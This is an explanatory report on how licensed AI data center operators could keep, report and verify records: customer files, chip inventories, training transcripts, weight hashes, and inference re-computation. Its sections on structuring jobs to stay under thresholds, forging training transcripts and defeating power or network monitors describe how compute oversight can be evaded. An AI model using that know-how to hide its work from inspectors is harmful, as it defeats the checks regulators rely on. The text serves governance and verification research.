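# Record Retention and Tamper-Evident Logging for Operators of Large AI Data Centers

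## What a large AI data center records, and what a license could add

Record retention laws require businesses to keep certain records for a set time so that officials can consult them later. Banks, airlines and telephone companies are already subject to such laws. Similar rules could apply to large AI data centers, where firms train and run AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs). A government that licensed these facilities could require their operators to keep customer files, job histories, chip inventories and access logs. It would have to set how long operators must keep each type of record (the retention period), counted from a stated event such as the closing of an account, and decide how inspectors can verify that nobody has altered the records. Operators already have much of this information because they need it to bill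 customers and repair machines.

### Renting capacity and using one's own

A compute operator is a firm that runs a large AI data center. A node is a single computer, often with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes that can share one task. A workload is the task itself, such as training a model or answering users' requests. These terms follow *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what operators can learn about how their machines are used.

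Many operators rent out their capacity. The customer signs a contract, connects over a network and decides what to run, while the operator supplies the hardware, power and cooling and charges by the hour. Other firms, such as Meta, build mainly for their own use, and some do both. A rental produces a bill, and because the two firms have opposing interests, each has reason to check it for the other's mistakes. An in-house training run, by contrast, has no outside customer to identify and may never produce an invoice.

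Heim and colleagues include in-house users in their scheme so that a technology company cannot escape it by labelling its usage internal. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested only that it could be desirable for such companies to keep records too, and left the question to further research.

### What a license condition does

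A license is permission to do something that would be illegal without it. The authority that grants a license can attach conditions, and an operator that breaks one risks losing the right to run the facility. At least one country, Singapore, has legislated for data center licenses. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. The ministry behind the bill, MDDI, gave two aims in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), which were the security and resilience of major cloud services and data centers, and the environmental sustainability of data centers.

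One of the two licenses covers any data center designed to supply at least 3 megawatts to its computing equipment. That is enough for a couple of thousand accelerators, at a little over a kilowatt each, including their share of the server. Any large commercial AI facility would need this license, and so would many data centers with no AI chips. The other license covers facilities of 10 megawatts or more and cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Neither license depends on the number of chips or training runs. Lee reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026) that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers meet one of those thresholds.

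The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in September, illustrates what a license can add to an ordinary statutory duty. The regulator may attach any conditions it chooses to data center licenses, for all licensees, a class of them or a single firm. It can later change those conditions without returning to parliament, normally after allowing at least 28 days for objections. Licensees must report on their compliance, usually every year, and the regulator may require an audit of the report. For a serious breach, the regulator can revoke the license or suspend it for up to a year. For a lesser one, it can censure the operator, shorten the license or reduce the electrical load at which the facility may run. Reducing the load would hurt an AI company much more than most fines.

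The bill's example conditions for data center licenses cover fees, opening dates, economic undertakings, energy sources and emissions. None mentions customers, computing jobs or chips. The bill's general power to set conditions looks broad enough to cover them, though an operator could object that a duty to keep training records has little to do with energy efficiency. The exemptions from the 3-megawatt license cover the government, public authorities, licensed utilities and research by educational institutions. A facility is not exempt just because it is in-house. The bill lets the minister set its start date, and in October officials were still working out the detailed rules.

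Other measures require data centers to report information but not to hold a license. Heim and colleagues cite a European Union directive under which data centers with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing equipment had to report their 2023 energy performance by May 2024. In the United States, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill that would make operators disclose their ownership and their energy and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes another bill, which would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The US chip rule of November 2026 involves licenses for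 shipping advanced chips to five countries, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026), not for running a data center.

### The classes of record

Heim and colleagues sorted the information available to operators into five classes and asked whether operators already collect each class and whether a customer could falsify it to avoid scrutiny. Two of the classes are telemetry, measurements that machines automatically produce about themselves.

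| Class of record | Typical entries | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and payment data | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware ordered, hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
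| Node telemetry | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | Operators usually cannot inspect it |

Most identity rules rely on the weakest class of record, the information customers supply about themselves. A customer can give a false name and address. Proposals for AI data centers therefore borrow know-your-customer (KYC) duties from banking, which require a firm to establish and verify who a customer is and who owns it. A bank's written procedure for identifying customers is called a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a term that the proposed US rule for cloud providers also uses. For the few customers able to pay for a very large cluster, Heim and colleagues suggest the more thorough checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence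 report on the people behind a company.

Billing data is much more reliable, because the operator produces it from its own allocation of machines. It shows how much hardware a customer held and for how long, but not what the customer did with it. Telemetry gives some indication of that use, but Heim and colleagues warn that collecting some of these measurements could expose details of the customer's data. The customer's code and data would show the use directly, but operators generally build their services so that their own staff cannot see them.

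These findings rest on published privacy policies from six companies, large and small, and on interviews that the researchers conducted between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are decent evidence that the records exist but weaker evidence of how complete they are, since a privacy policy sets out what a firm may collect, which may be more than it does collect. The evidence also comes from firms that rent out capacity, so it is of little use for judging operators that train only their own models.

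A larger gap is that the last column considers only customers. A customer cannot rewrite the operator's billing database, but the operator can, as can an employee with the right password. If the operator is the firm under inspection, "very hard to falsify" no longer holds for any row. Several technical proposals start from this problem. A tamper-evident record is built so that a later change can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. An append-only log lets an operator add entries but not change or remove them without detection. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running.

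Two further classes of record belong on a licensing authority's list, though Heim and colleagues mention them only in connection with security. A chip inventory lists each accelerator by model, serial number and location, with the dates on which it arrived, moved and left. The model indicates the chip's speed, which US export rules express as total processing performance (TPP). Operators already have to maintain hardware and dispose of it securely, which they could hardly do without such a list. Staff and administrator access logs show who entered a machine hall and who logged in with special rights. These logs matter because an administrator is often the person best placed to alter the other records. The operator or its staff are much more likely than the customer to be tempted to falsify either class of record.

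### Keeping, reporting, checking, opening

Arguments about these records often run four separate duties together.

Keeping a record means collecting information and storing it until the retention period ends. It requires no analysis, and a firm can do it for years without an official seeing the records. Reporting means sending information to an authority without being asked, on a schedule or when something happens, such as the start of a very large training run. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases operators should hold information internally and release it only when an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires it.

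Checking a record means comparing it with something else to find out whether it is true. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the operator checks its customers' declarations. For example, if a developer declares that it trained several small models, the operator compares that declaration with the machines' actual usage. A licensing authority also needs a way to check the operator. Singapore's bill lets the regulator order an audit by either the licensee or an auditor the regulator chooses, and these two options provide very different levels of assurance. Opening a record means letting an official see it, either by answering a written demand or by admitting an inspector to the building. The Singapore bill includes powers to require both.

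The duties to report, to keep records, and to give inspectors access are each weak alone. If operators only have to report, the authority receives summaries but lacks the meter readings or logs it needs to show that one was misleading. If they only have to keep records, a gap in the files may be discovered only after an accident, when it is too late to fill. Access for inspectors is of little use if the operator has already deleted the records, which is lawful when no rule requires keeping them.

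### The paper trail of one training job

Suppose that a start-up rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days to train a language model.

The records begin with the contract, when the operator opens a customer file listing the company's legal name, tax number, bank details, signatories and the hardware it ordered. The operator then reserves specific machines, which links the order to serial numbers in the chip inventory. An administrator creates accounts for the start-up's engineers, and the access log records each one. When the engineers upload their training data, the operator can measure the volume of traffic but would not normally see the contents.

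When the engineers start the run, the scheduler, which assigns tasks to machines, creates a job record with the account, the start time and the machines in use. If a customer rents whole machines and runs its own scheduler on them, the operator's record may show only a single 30-day reservation, whether the customer trained one model in that time or twenty. While the job runs, the operator collects telemetry on the cluster's power draw and network traffic, and may also collect it on the activity of each chip.

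On the twelfth day a node with eight accelerators fails, and a technician takes six hours to replace it. The door system logs the technician's badge, the inventory records eight chips going out and eight coming in, and the telemetry has a gap. The operator owes the customer a credit for 48 accelerator-hours. An inspector who found the credit without the badge entry, or new serial numbers without a record of a repair, would have reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

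At the end the start-up copies its model out, which appears as outbound traffic, and the operator closes the job record and sends the final invoice. Before the credit, the bill comes to 10,000 accelerators × 720 hours, or 7.2 million accelerator-hours. That figure also puts a ceiling on the computing involved. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the total is

7.2 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

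Heim and colleagues call this kind of quantity a compute budget. No single workload within the rental can have used more than this, and the actual figure will be lower because chips do not run at full speed for a month. At 40 percent of the maximum, the figure would be about 10^25.

Other parties hold some of these records. The start-up has its own copy of the contract and the invoice, its bank has a record of the payment, and the electricity company has the meter readings. If the operator falsified its billing records, anyone who compared them with these could find the discrepancy. If the operator had trained the model for itself, there would be no contract, invoice or payment, and nearly all the remaining records, apart from the electricity bill, would be the operator's own accounts of its conduct.

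Public use of a model adds two kinds of records to the machine records. Usage metadata covers the account, time, model, volume and network address of each request. Request content is what the user sent and what the model answered. The firm that offers the model to the public may hold both, while an operator that only rents machines to that firm may hold neither.

People disagree about what a license should require operators to do with these records. Under the bank-style approach that Egan and Heim developed for the United States, operators would verify their largest customers, keep files on them and their usage, and open those files when an authority asks. Others propose append-only logs and attestation, so that an inspector can check the records without taking the operator's word. A third view is that operators should keep as little as possible, because files can leak and a later government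 can use them in ways nobody agreed to when the record-keeping duty began.

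## The case for bank-style records opened on request

A bank keeps a file on each account holder, and investigators can see it only if they have legal grounds. People who want a similar duty for compute operators first point to a gap in export controls. When Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in 2023, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting.

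Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. An operator can cut off a rental at any time, but the government can't recall an exported chip or control how it is used. They also expected that under a ban, American firms would lose market share while China built up its own supply. Supervised rental seemed safer to them, provided someone knew who the customers were and how much computing power they were using.

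### What the file would contain

The duty would apply when the total number of operations exceeded a threshold. Operators can estimate that total from their billing data. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at first to about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, because they expected the riskiest models to appear at the largest scale. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

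An operator usually learns the size of a very large rental when the customer orders it, but some customers add capacity gradually. For these customers, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold before passing the identity checks would lose access.

The file would hold the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number. It would also list the company's directors, senior managers, board members, key personnel and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. For each person, the operator would record a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. The operator would then check the details against government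 registries.

The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the machines for. During the rental, the operator would look for signs that the explanation no longer fitted, such as a jump in capacity or a pattern of use that suggested training when the customer had said it was only running a finished model. The operator would also record each decision to grant or refuse capacity above the threshold. Refusals could matter as much as grants, because a company turned away by one operator can try another, and the first operator's note may be the only trace of the attempt.

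Operators would give the government some of this information without a request. They would report any customer that matched an official high-risk profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, could not explain its funding, or wanted far more computing power than the leading models of the day required.

### What officials would use it for

Heim and colleagues give three purposes for record keeping, each of which calls for a different level of detail. The least intrusive is to show a government how quickly demand for computing is growing and who lacks access to it, for which aggregated and anonymized usage figures would be enough. The second is to link accounts to real companies, using the identity file, so that an authority can enforce export controls or check that a developer holds any certificate the law requires. The third is to investigate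 AI systems that malfunction and cause injury or financial loss. Investigators need to trace how the system was developed and deployed and who was responsible, which may take detailed records of particular jobs. Heim and colleagues note that a developer acting unlawfully may not keep adequate records of its own.

They therefore suggest two levels of access. Regulators could obtain high-level data on computing use on request, while detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. In the example of the start-up that rented 10,000 accelerators, a regulator might learn the total accelerator-hours on request, but would need an investigation to see the job records and telemetry. Heim and colleagues do not specify which data belong to each level, so a licensing authority would have to decide.

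The advantage of this arrangement over routine reporting is that officials would never read most of the files. The drawback is that officials who can only request records have to know whom to ask about, so the reports on high-risk customers are more important than they may first appear.

### Why the cost might be low

Banks have to screen ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected their own scheme to cost far less, because only a few operators had enough chips to be covered and only a handful of models would have crossed the threshold. A company that can afford to rent that much computing has already given its ownership details to its bank. It also normally negotiates with the operator's sales staff, who may already check that it can pay. Egan and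 Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. Because operators already collect most of the usage data, the new duty would mainly be to keep it longer and in better order.

The number of customers is the weakest part of this argument. Egan and Heim expected it to rise as training runs grew. A count of chip-hours also includes experiments, which they note can bring a developer's total to two to four times the computing in the final training run. It includes running a finished model as well. At 40 percent of maximum speed, the start-up's 10,000 accelerators would pass 10^26 operations in about 300 days just by answering users' requests. Still, when a company is spending tens of millions of dollars on computing, checking its owners adds little to the cost. The critics whom Heim and colleagues cite objected to a broader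 proposed Commerce Department rule, which would cover every foreign cloud customer.

### Firms that use their own machines

A scheme limited to rentals would miss much of the industry. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was done by the largest data center companies or in close partnership with them. An exemption for in-house use would also give developers a reason to buy machines instead of renting them.

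The comparison with banking is weaker when a company trains on its own machines, because it then keeps the records on itself. Heim and colleagues liken this to a corporation that runs its own bank. They see a similar problem when an operator has a large financial stake in its customer, since both gain from rapid progress and have reason to agree on a false report. For these cases they suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules that make an operating license depend on compliance. Inspectors would then have to visit the data center, which goes beyond opening records on request.

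### SB 1047 and later bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made part of this scheme law. It was mainly a safety bill for AI developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The California State Assembly described the operators' duties as "know your customer" requirements in a June 2024 analysis. They would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which in most cases meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

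| | Egan and Heim | California Legislature, SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration details, directors, board | Identity, contact details, means and source of payment |
| Beneficial owners | Identified and checked | No requirement |
| Purpose | General description | Business purpose, and whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| During use | Changes in capacity and pattern of use | Network addresses, with date and time of each access |
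| Retention period | None proposed | Seven years |
| Access | Reports on high-risk customers; other records for investigations | Attorney General, on request |

The bill was looser than the rules for banks in several ways. An operator could have accepted a shell company as a customer without asking who owned it, and would have had to validate the customer's information only if the customer returned for another large job. The seven-year retention period applied to "appropriate records of actions taken" under the section, but the bill did not specify what event would start the period. A separate clause required operators to retain network addresses and access times but set no retention period.

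The lowest maximum fine for operators was $50,000, or 0.05 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run in question, and fines for related violations could not exceed $10 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order compliance. Egan and Heim had wanted substantial penalties because American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators began to fine them.

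The definition of a cluster also left a gap, because it covered only those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 accelerators at 10^15 each. A cluster at that threshold would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days if it ran at 40 percent of its maximum speed. A cluster half that size could do the same work in two months, and its operator would have had no duty to keep a file. Heim and colleagues had pointed out that the same threshold, in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked), would exclude some clusters able to train the most advanced models.

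The section did not cover in-house training, because its duties applied only when there was a customer. The bill did require developers to keep their safety protocols and test results for as long as a model was available, plus five years. Those documents would show how a company had tested its model, but not what its machines had run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss the operators' records, so the veto is poor evidence that he thought the record-keeping too burdensome. His objection still applies to any scheme with a computing threshold, including Egan and Heim's. They had accepted that some small models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but preferred to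 address those with other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to cover every model would produce too much information to be useful.

California's next attempt, *SB 53* (2025), dropped this approach and puts its main duties on large developers. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill is narrower than its predecessor and requires these developers to publish safety protocols and a transparency report for each model they release.

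Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, objecting that foreign adversaries could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Egan and Heim had described this gap three years earlier. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026), but companies could still choose not to investigate their customers.

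### Splitting a job to stay under the threshold

Any published threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. Bank customers responded to the $10,000 reporting limit by splitting large payments into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime under US law. An AI developer could likewise split a training run across several accounts or operators.

A customer who splits a job among accounts at one operator is easier to catch than one who spreads it across several operators, because an operator can see all of its own machines. Egan and Heim would make the operator responsible for noticing when several customers are really one. When the work is spread across operators, none of them can see all of it. Egan and Heim suggest that operators compare information, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. They point to a statement in which US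 antitrust authorities accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

Heim and colleagues also argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten operators to build the next one unnoticed. Few companies have enough chips to take even one share, and training across so many sites would be slow and awkward. A developer might instead train in stages, moving from one operator to the next. Each stage would still need a very large cluster, so Heim and colleagues would have operators measure the rate of computing as well as the total.

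This reply is persuasive when a developer is trying to get a full generation ahead. It is much weaker when the developer needs only twice the threshold, because it could split the work among three operators. If better training methods bring a dangerous model below the threshold, its developer does not have to split the work at all. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but operators would then have to keep files on more customers.

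Successful splitting would also make the records less useful to investigators. Each operator would have seen a customer below the threshold, so it would have no ownership file, only whatever billing data it had chosen to keep. Egan and Heim mention a possible remedy in which operators make light identity checks on all cloud customers and keep the full file only for the largest. Investigators would then have a name to start from at each operator. But the checks would cover the many small customers whose exclusion is the main reason to expect the scheme to be cheap.

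## The case for records that can be checked without trusting the operator

An inspector who reads a bank-style file sees only what the operator chose to put in it. When the operator trains its own models, outsiders have few records to compare with that file. The problem is worse between rival states. If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would depend on records from companies under the other's control, and a government that wanted to cheat could order several companies to keep matching false records.

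*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a set of records for cases where inspectors cannot trust the operator. It assumes a "covert adversary", a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Because inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, such a party would answer every request and hand over plausible files. Inspectors therefore need a way to detect false files.

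*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that others are doing the same. It adds that governments without such checks tend to use blunt measures, such as export controls that block harmless uses of chips along with military ones. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both countries, examines how the United States and China might check each other's commitments, but cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

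### Fingerprints, transcripts and re-runs

During training, each accelerator chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work at random moments, copy those weights to the operator's storage and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short string that acts as a fingerprint of the data. The same data always produce the same hash, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same one. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

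In Shavit's numerical example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. At that rate, during the start-up's 30-day job on 10,000 rented accelerators, each chip would have a 95 percent chance of taking at least one snapshot, and all the chips together would take about 30,000.

A hash does not reveal how the developer trained the model, so the developer would also keep a training transcript. This would contain the settings, the data in the order the model received them, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The settings and data almost completely determine the weights, so only a true transcript should lead to the weights that the chip recorded.

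An inspection would have four steps:

1. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry of owners, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
2. For each hash, the developer supplies a hashed transcript of the job. Small jobs need transcripts too, because the weights on one chip do not show how large the job was.
3. The developer loads the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. Software there confirms that the transcript matches the hashes.
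4. The cluster re-runs a few segments of the training and tests whether the job followed the rules.

Re-running the whole job would cost as much as the original training. The inspectors instead pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints. Starting from the first one, *W*ᵢ, the cluster repeats the next *k* training steps with the recorded data and arrives at its own version of the second, *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

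‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where *W*ᵢ₊ₖ is the checkpoint in the transcript and ε is a small allowance for the slight differences that hardware produces between two runs of the same job. On the same cluster, the inspectors could measure how much computing the job used, what kinds of data went into it and how the finished model performs on agreed tests. They would see the results but not the data or the weights.

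Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could examine enough chips to catch a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with 90 percent probability, within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes that there are 10 million chips worldwide and that each inspector can check 1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

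### What remains unsolved in training checks

Shavit calls the scheme a high-level design, not a finished system. Its most serious problem is forgery. Researchers had already produced false transcripts that passed an early version of the re-run test. A state would have more resources than they did, would know the true transcript, and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself.

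One defense is to make the developer record a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will capture. This works poorly for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests two further defenses. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The second lets an inspector test whether a given item was in the training data, because a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it. The paper's procedures caught every attack then known from earlier research and many others, but no experiment can rule out an attack that nobody has published.

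Another problem is that firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator had agreed to have monitored, and an operator determined to cheat would use the exempt ones.

### Recomputing a model's answers

Several newer proposals check inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, which is easier to repeat than training. But the same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same request, because chips round after each addition and the order of additions varies. *DiFR* (2025) treats these differences as noise and tests statistically whether they are larger than honest computing would produce. An adversary can still hide something within the permitted noise.

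Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this apparent noise is predictable if the operator records five things: the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. The first four seldom change, and the fifth adds one whole number per step. The operator also keeps a hash of one intermediate result from late in the computation. An inspector with access to the inputs repeats the computation, on the same type of chip or with software that imitates its rounding, and compares the hashes. A match indicates that the declared model, hardware and software produced the answer.

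Cankaya, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built the imitation software and tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model. For one of the two main components of the model's layers, the software reproduced every value compared on four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, it reproduced all 71 million values compared. The method fails with a few software routines that add numbers in a truly random order, though these have become rare.

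Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If an operator misreports a share *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1 percent and 3,200 checks, it is about 96 percent, however many records the operator holds. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 to 32,000 answers a day would take 3 to 275 server processors, depending on the number and length of the answers. Allowing for the work of imitating the chips raises the estimate at least tenfold.

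With a cryptographic proof, the inspector would not have to repeat any computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That rules out proving every response, but proving one in 10,000 would add only about 1 percent to the operator's work.

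None of this work on inference extends to training, where more of the software adds numbers in a random order, according to Cankaya. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that inference checks could support a complete pause on training, in which operators ran only permitted models. An agreement that allowed limited training would need training checks, which are harder to build.

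### Finding work that nobody declared

Re-running samples shows whether the declared records are true, but it would not reveal a job that the operator left out of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes to catch such omissions at the edge of the data center. Devices on every outside cable would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator would store the traffic. Inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which would be checked in a secure facility so that the inspectors never read it. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors.

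An operator could still run a secret job, but it would have trouble getting the trained model out of the building through the monitored cables. Inspectors would also have to watch for other ways out. The device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storing the traffic would be a much larger burden. Their working assumption is that everything users send to a model and everything the model answers would be kept for as long as the agreement requires.

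Power readings can also help reveal a large hidden job, because it consumes electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) warns that even a perfectly trustworthy meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Inspectors therefore need to re-run work as well as read the meter. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), power data limit hidden computing much more tightly once inspectors can repeat the declared work. The same paper reports a test of a monitor that compares a chip's electrical current with a reference set of declared workloads. The monitor worked when the set was complete. When a declared workload was missing from the set, the monitor could fail unnoticed, because it raised no more false alarms than a working one.

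Chips could also generate the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would issue a receipt for each workload. A developer could then show that no receipt belonged to a forbidden training run and that the receipts added up to the full capacity of its data centers. This works only if both sides trust the hardware that signs the receipts.

Baker and colleagues propose combining such methods so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the rest. They describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect the first three layers, which are technical, to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain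 because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### What the operator would pay for

Under Shavit's scheme, the largest files would be checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes. If the start-up saved a 5-terabyte checkpoint every hour, its month of training would produce 3.6 petabytes. Someone would have to store these checkpoints until the inspection ended, so the retention period might sensibly end then instead of after a fixed number of years. In a rental, the customer would probably store them, since it has the data and the weights. A license condition would bind only the operator, so the operator would have to pass the duty on to the customer in its contracts.

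Snapshots also take time. Chips in a training run work in step, so a pause on one may hold up the others. If every pause stopped the whole cluster, taking 30,000 snapshots in a month would use a little over 1 percent of the start-up's machine time with one-second pauses and nearly 12 percent with ten-second pauses. Shavit considers a total overhead of 1 percent much easier to accept than 20 percent.

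Making computation repeatable also used to add substantial overhead. Cankaya cites an earlier method that slowed inference by about 20 percent, but also a 2026 report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described the overhead as minimal. Recording the number of requests in each step avoids most of this overhead.

The hardware will take longer. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme requires, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing. Their list of unfinished work also includes tamper-proof server enclosures, mutually trusted clusters and better tests for forged data and code.

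### Whether an ordinary audit is enough at home

A licensing authority may have less need for records it can check without trusting the operator because, unlike a foreign government, it can subpoena the electricity company, question employees under oath and prosecute executives. Shavit acknowledges that domestic regulators can already rely on penalties and record-keeping duties. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspections are possible now but take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

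In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user, along with the code and datasets for research jobs. Each company would publish a breakdown of its computing, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's job into confirming that the computing it can see was used as the company claims and confirming that there is no other computing.

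Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million accelerators, that is 60,000 accelerators. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, those 60,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 48 days.

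How much checking a license needs depends on what it restricts. If it only requires operators to know their customers, they gain little by falsifying a customer's file, and an ordinary audit should be enough. If it caps the training a company may do on its own machines, the company could gain a great deal from a false record, and there would be no customer with a copy for the auditor to compare.

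A domestic authority could still adopt the cheapest parts early. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs now. This would commit them to one version of events before they knew what an inspector might ask, though it would not prove that they had trained nothing else. The hashes would cost very little, but they would be useful only while someone kept the underlying data.

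## The case for keeping few records

Cloud companies and civil-liberties groups regard mandatory record-keeping as a harm in itself. Files can leak, and honest customers lose some privacy as soon as an operator opens a file on them, even if no official ever reads it. On this view, a government should require a record only when it can show that the record would prevent a greater harm.

Much of this case appears in responses to a rule that the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024. The rule would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, keep records on them and report certain large AI training runs.

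### Reach and cost

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized firms such as web hosts and cloud providers, objected first to the rule's scope. The rule would cover any service that lets customers run software that is "not predefined" on its computing resources, but it defined neither "software" nor "predefined." On a broad reading, it could cover blogging platforms and online photo storage. The Commerce Department's low estimate was 25 affected providers, but the coalition pointed to a census category that fitted the definition better and contained more than 17,000 companies.

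The rule was aimed at foreigners, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The coalition expected that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would lead cautious firms to demand identity documents from Americans too.

The department estimated that each check would cost $39 and that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 affected accounts a year, for a total of at most $39,000 a year. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, which would put the cost of 1,000 reviews between $500,000 and $4.5 million. But the survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software, and a bank's review can involve much more than checking one person's passport. A better guide comes from one of the coalition's members, which estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up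 identity checks. The company would also need secure storage for documents it didn't want to collect.

### Whether customer files stop abuse

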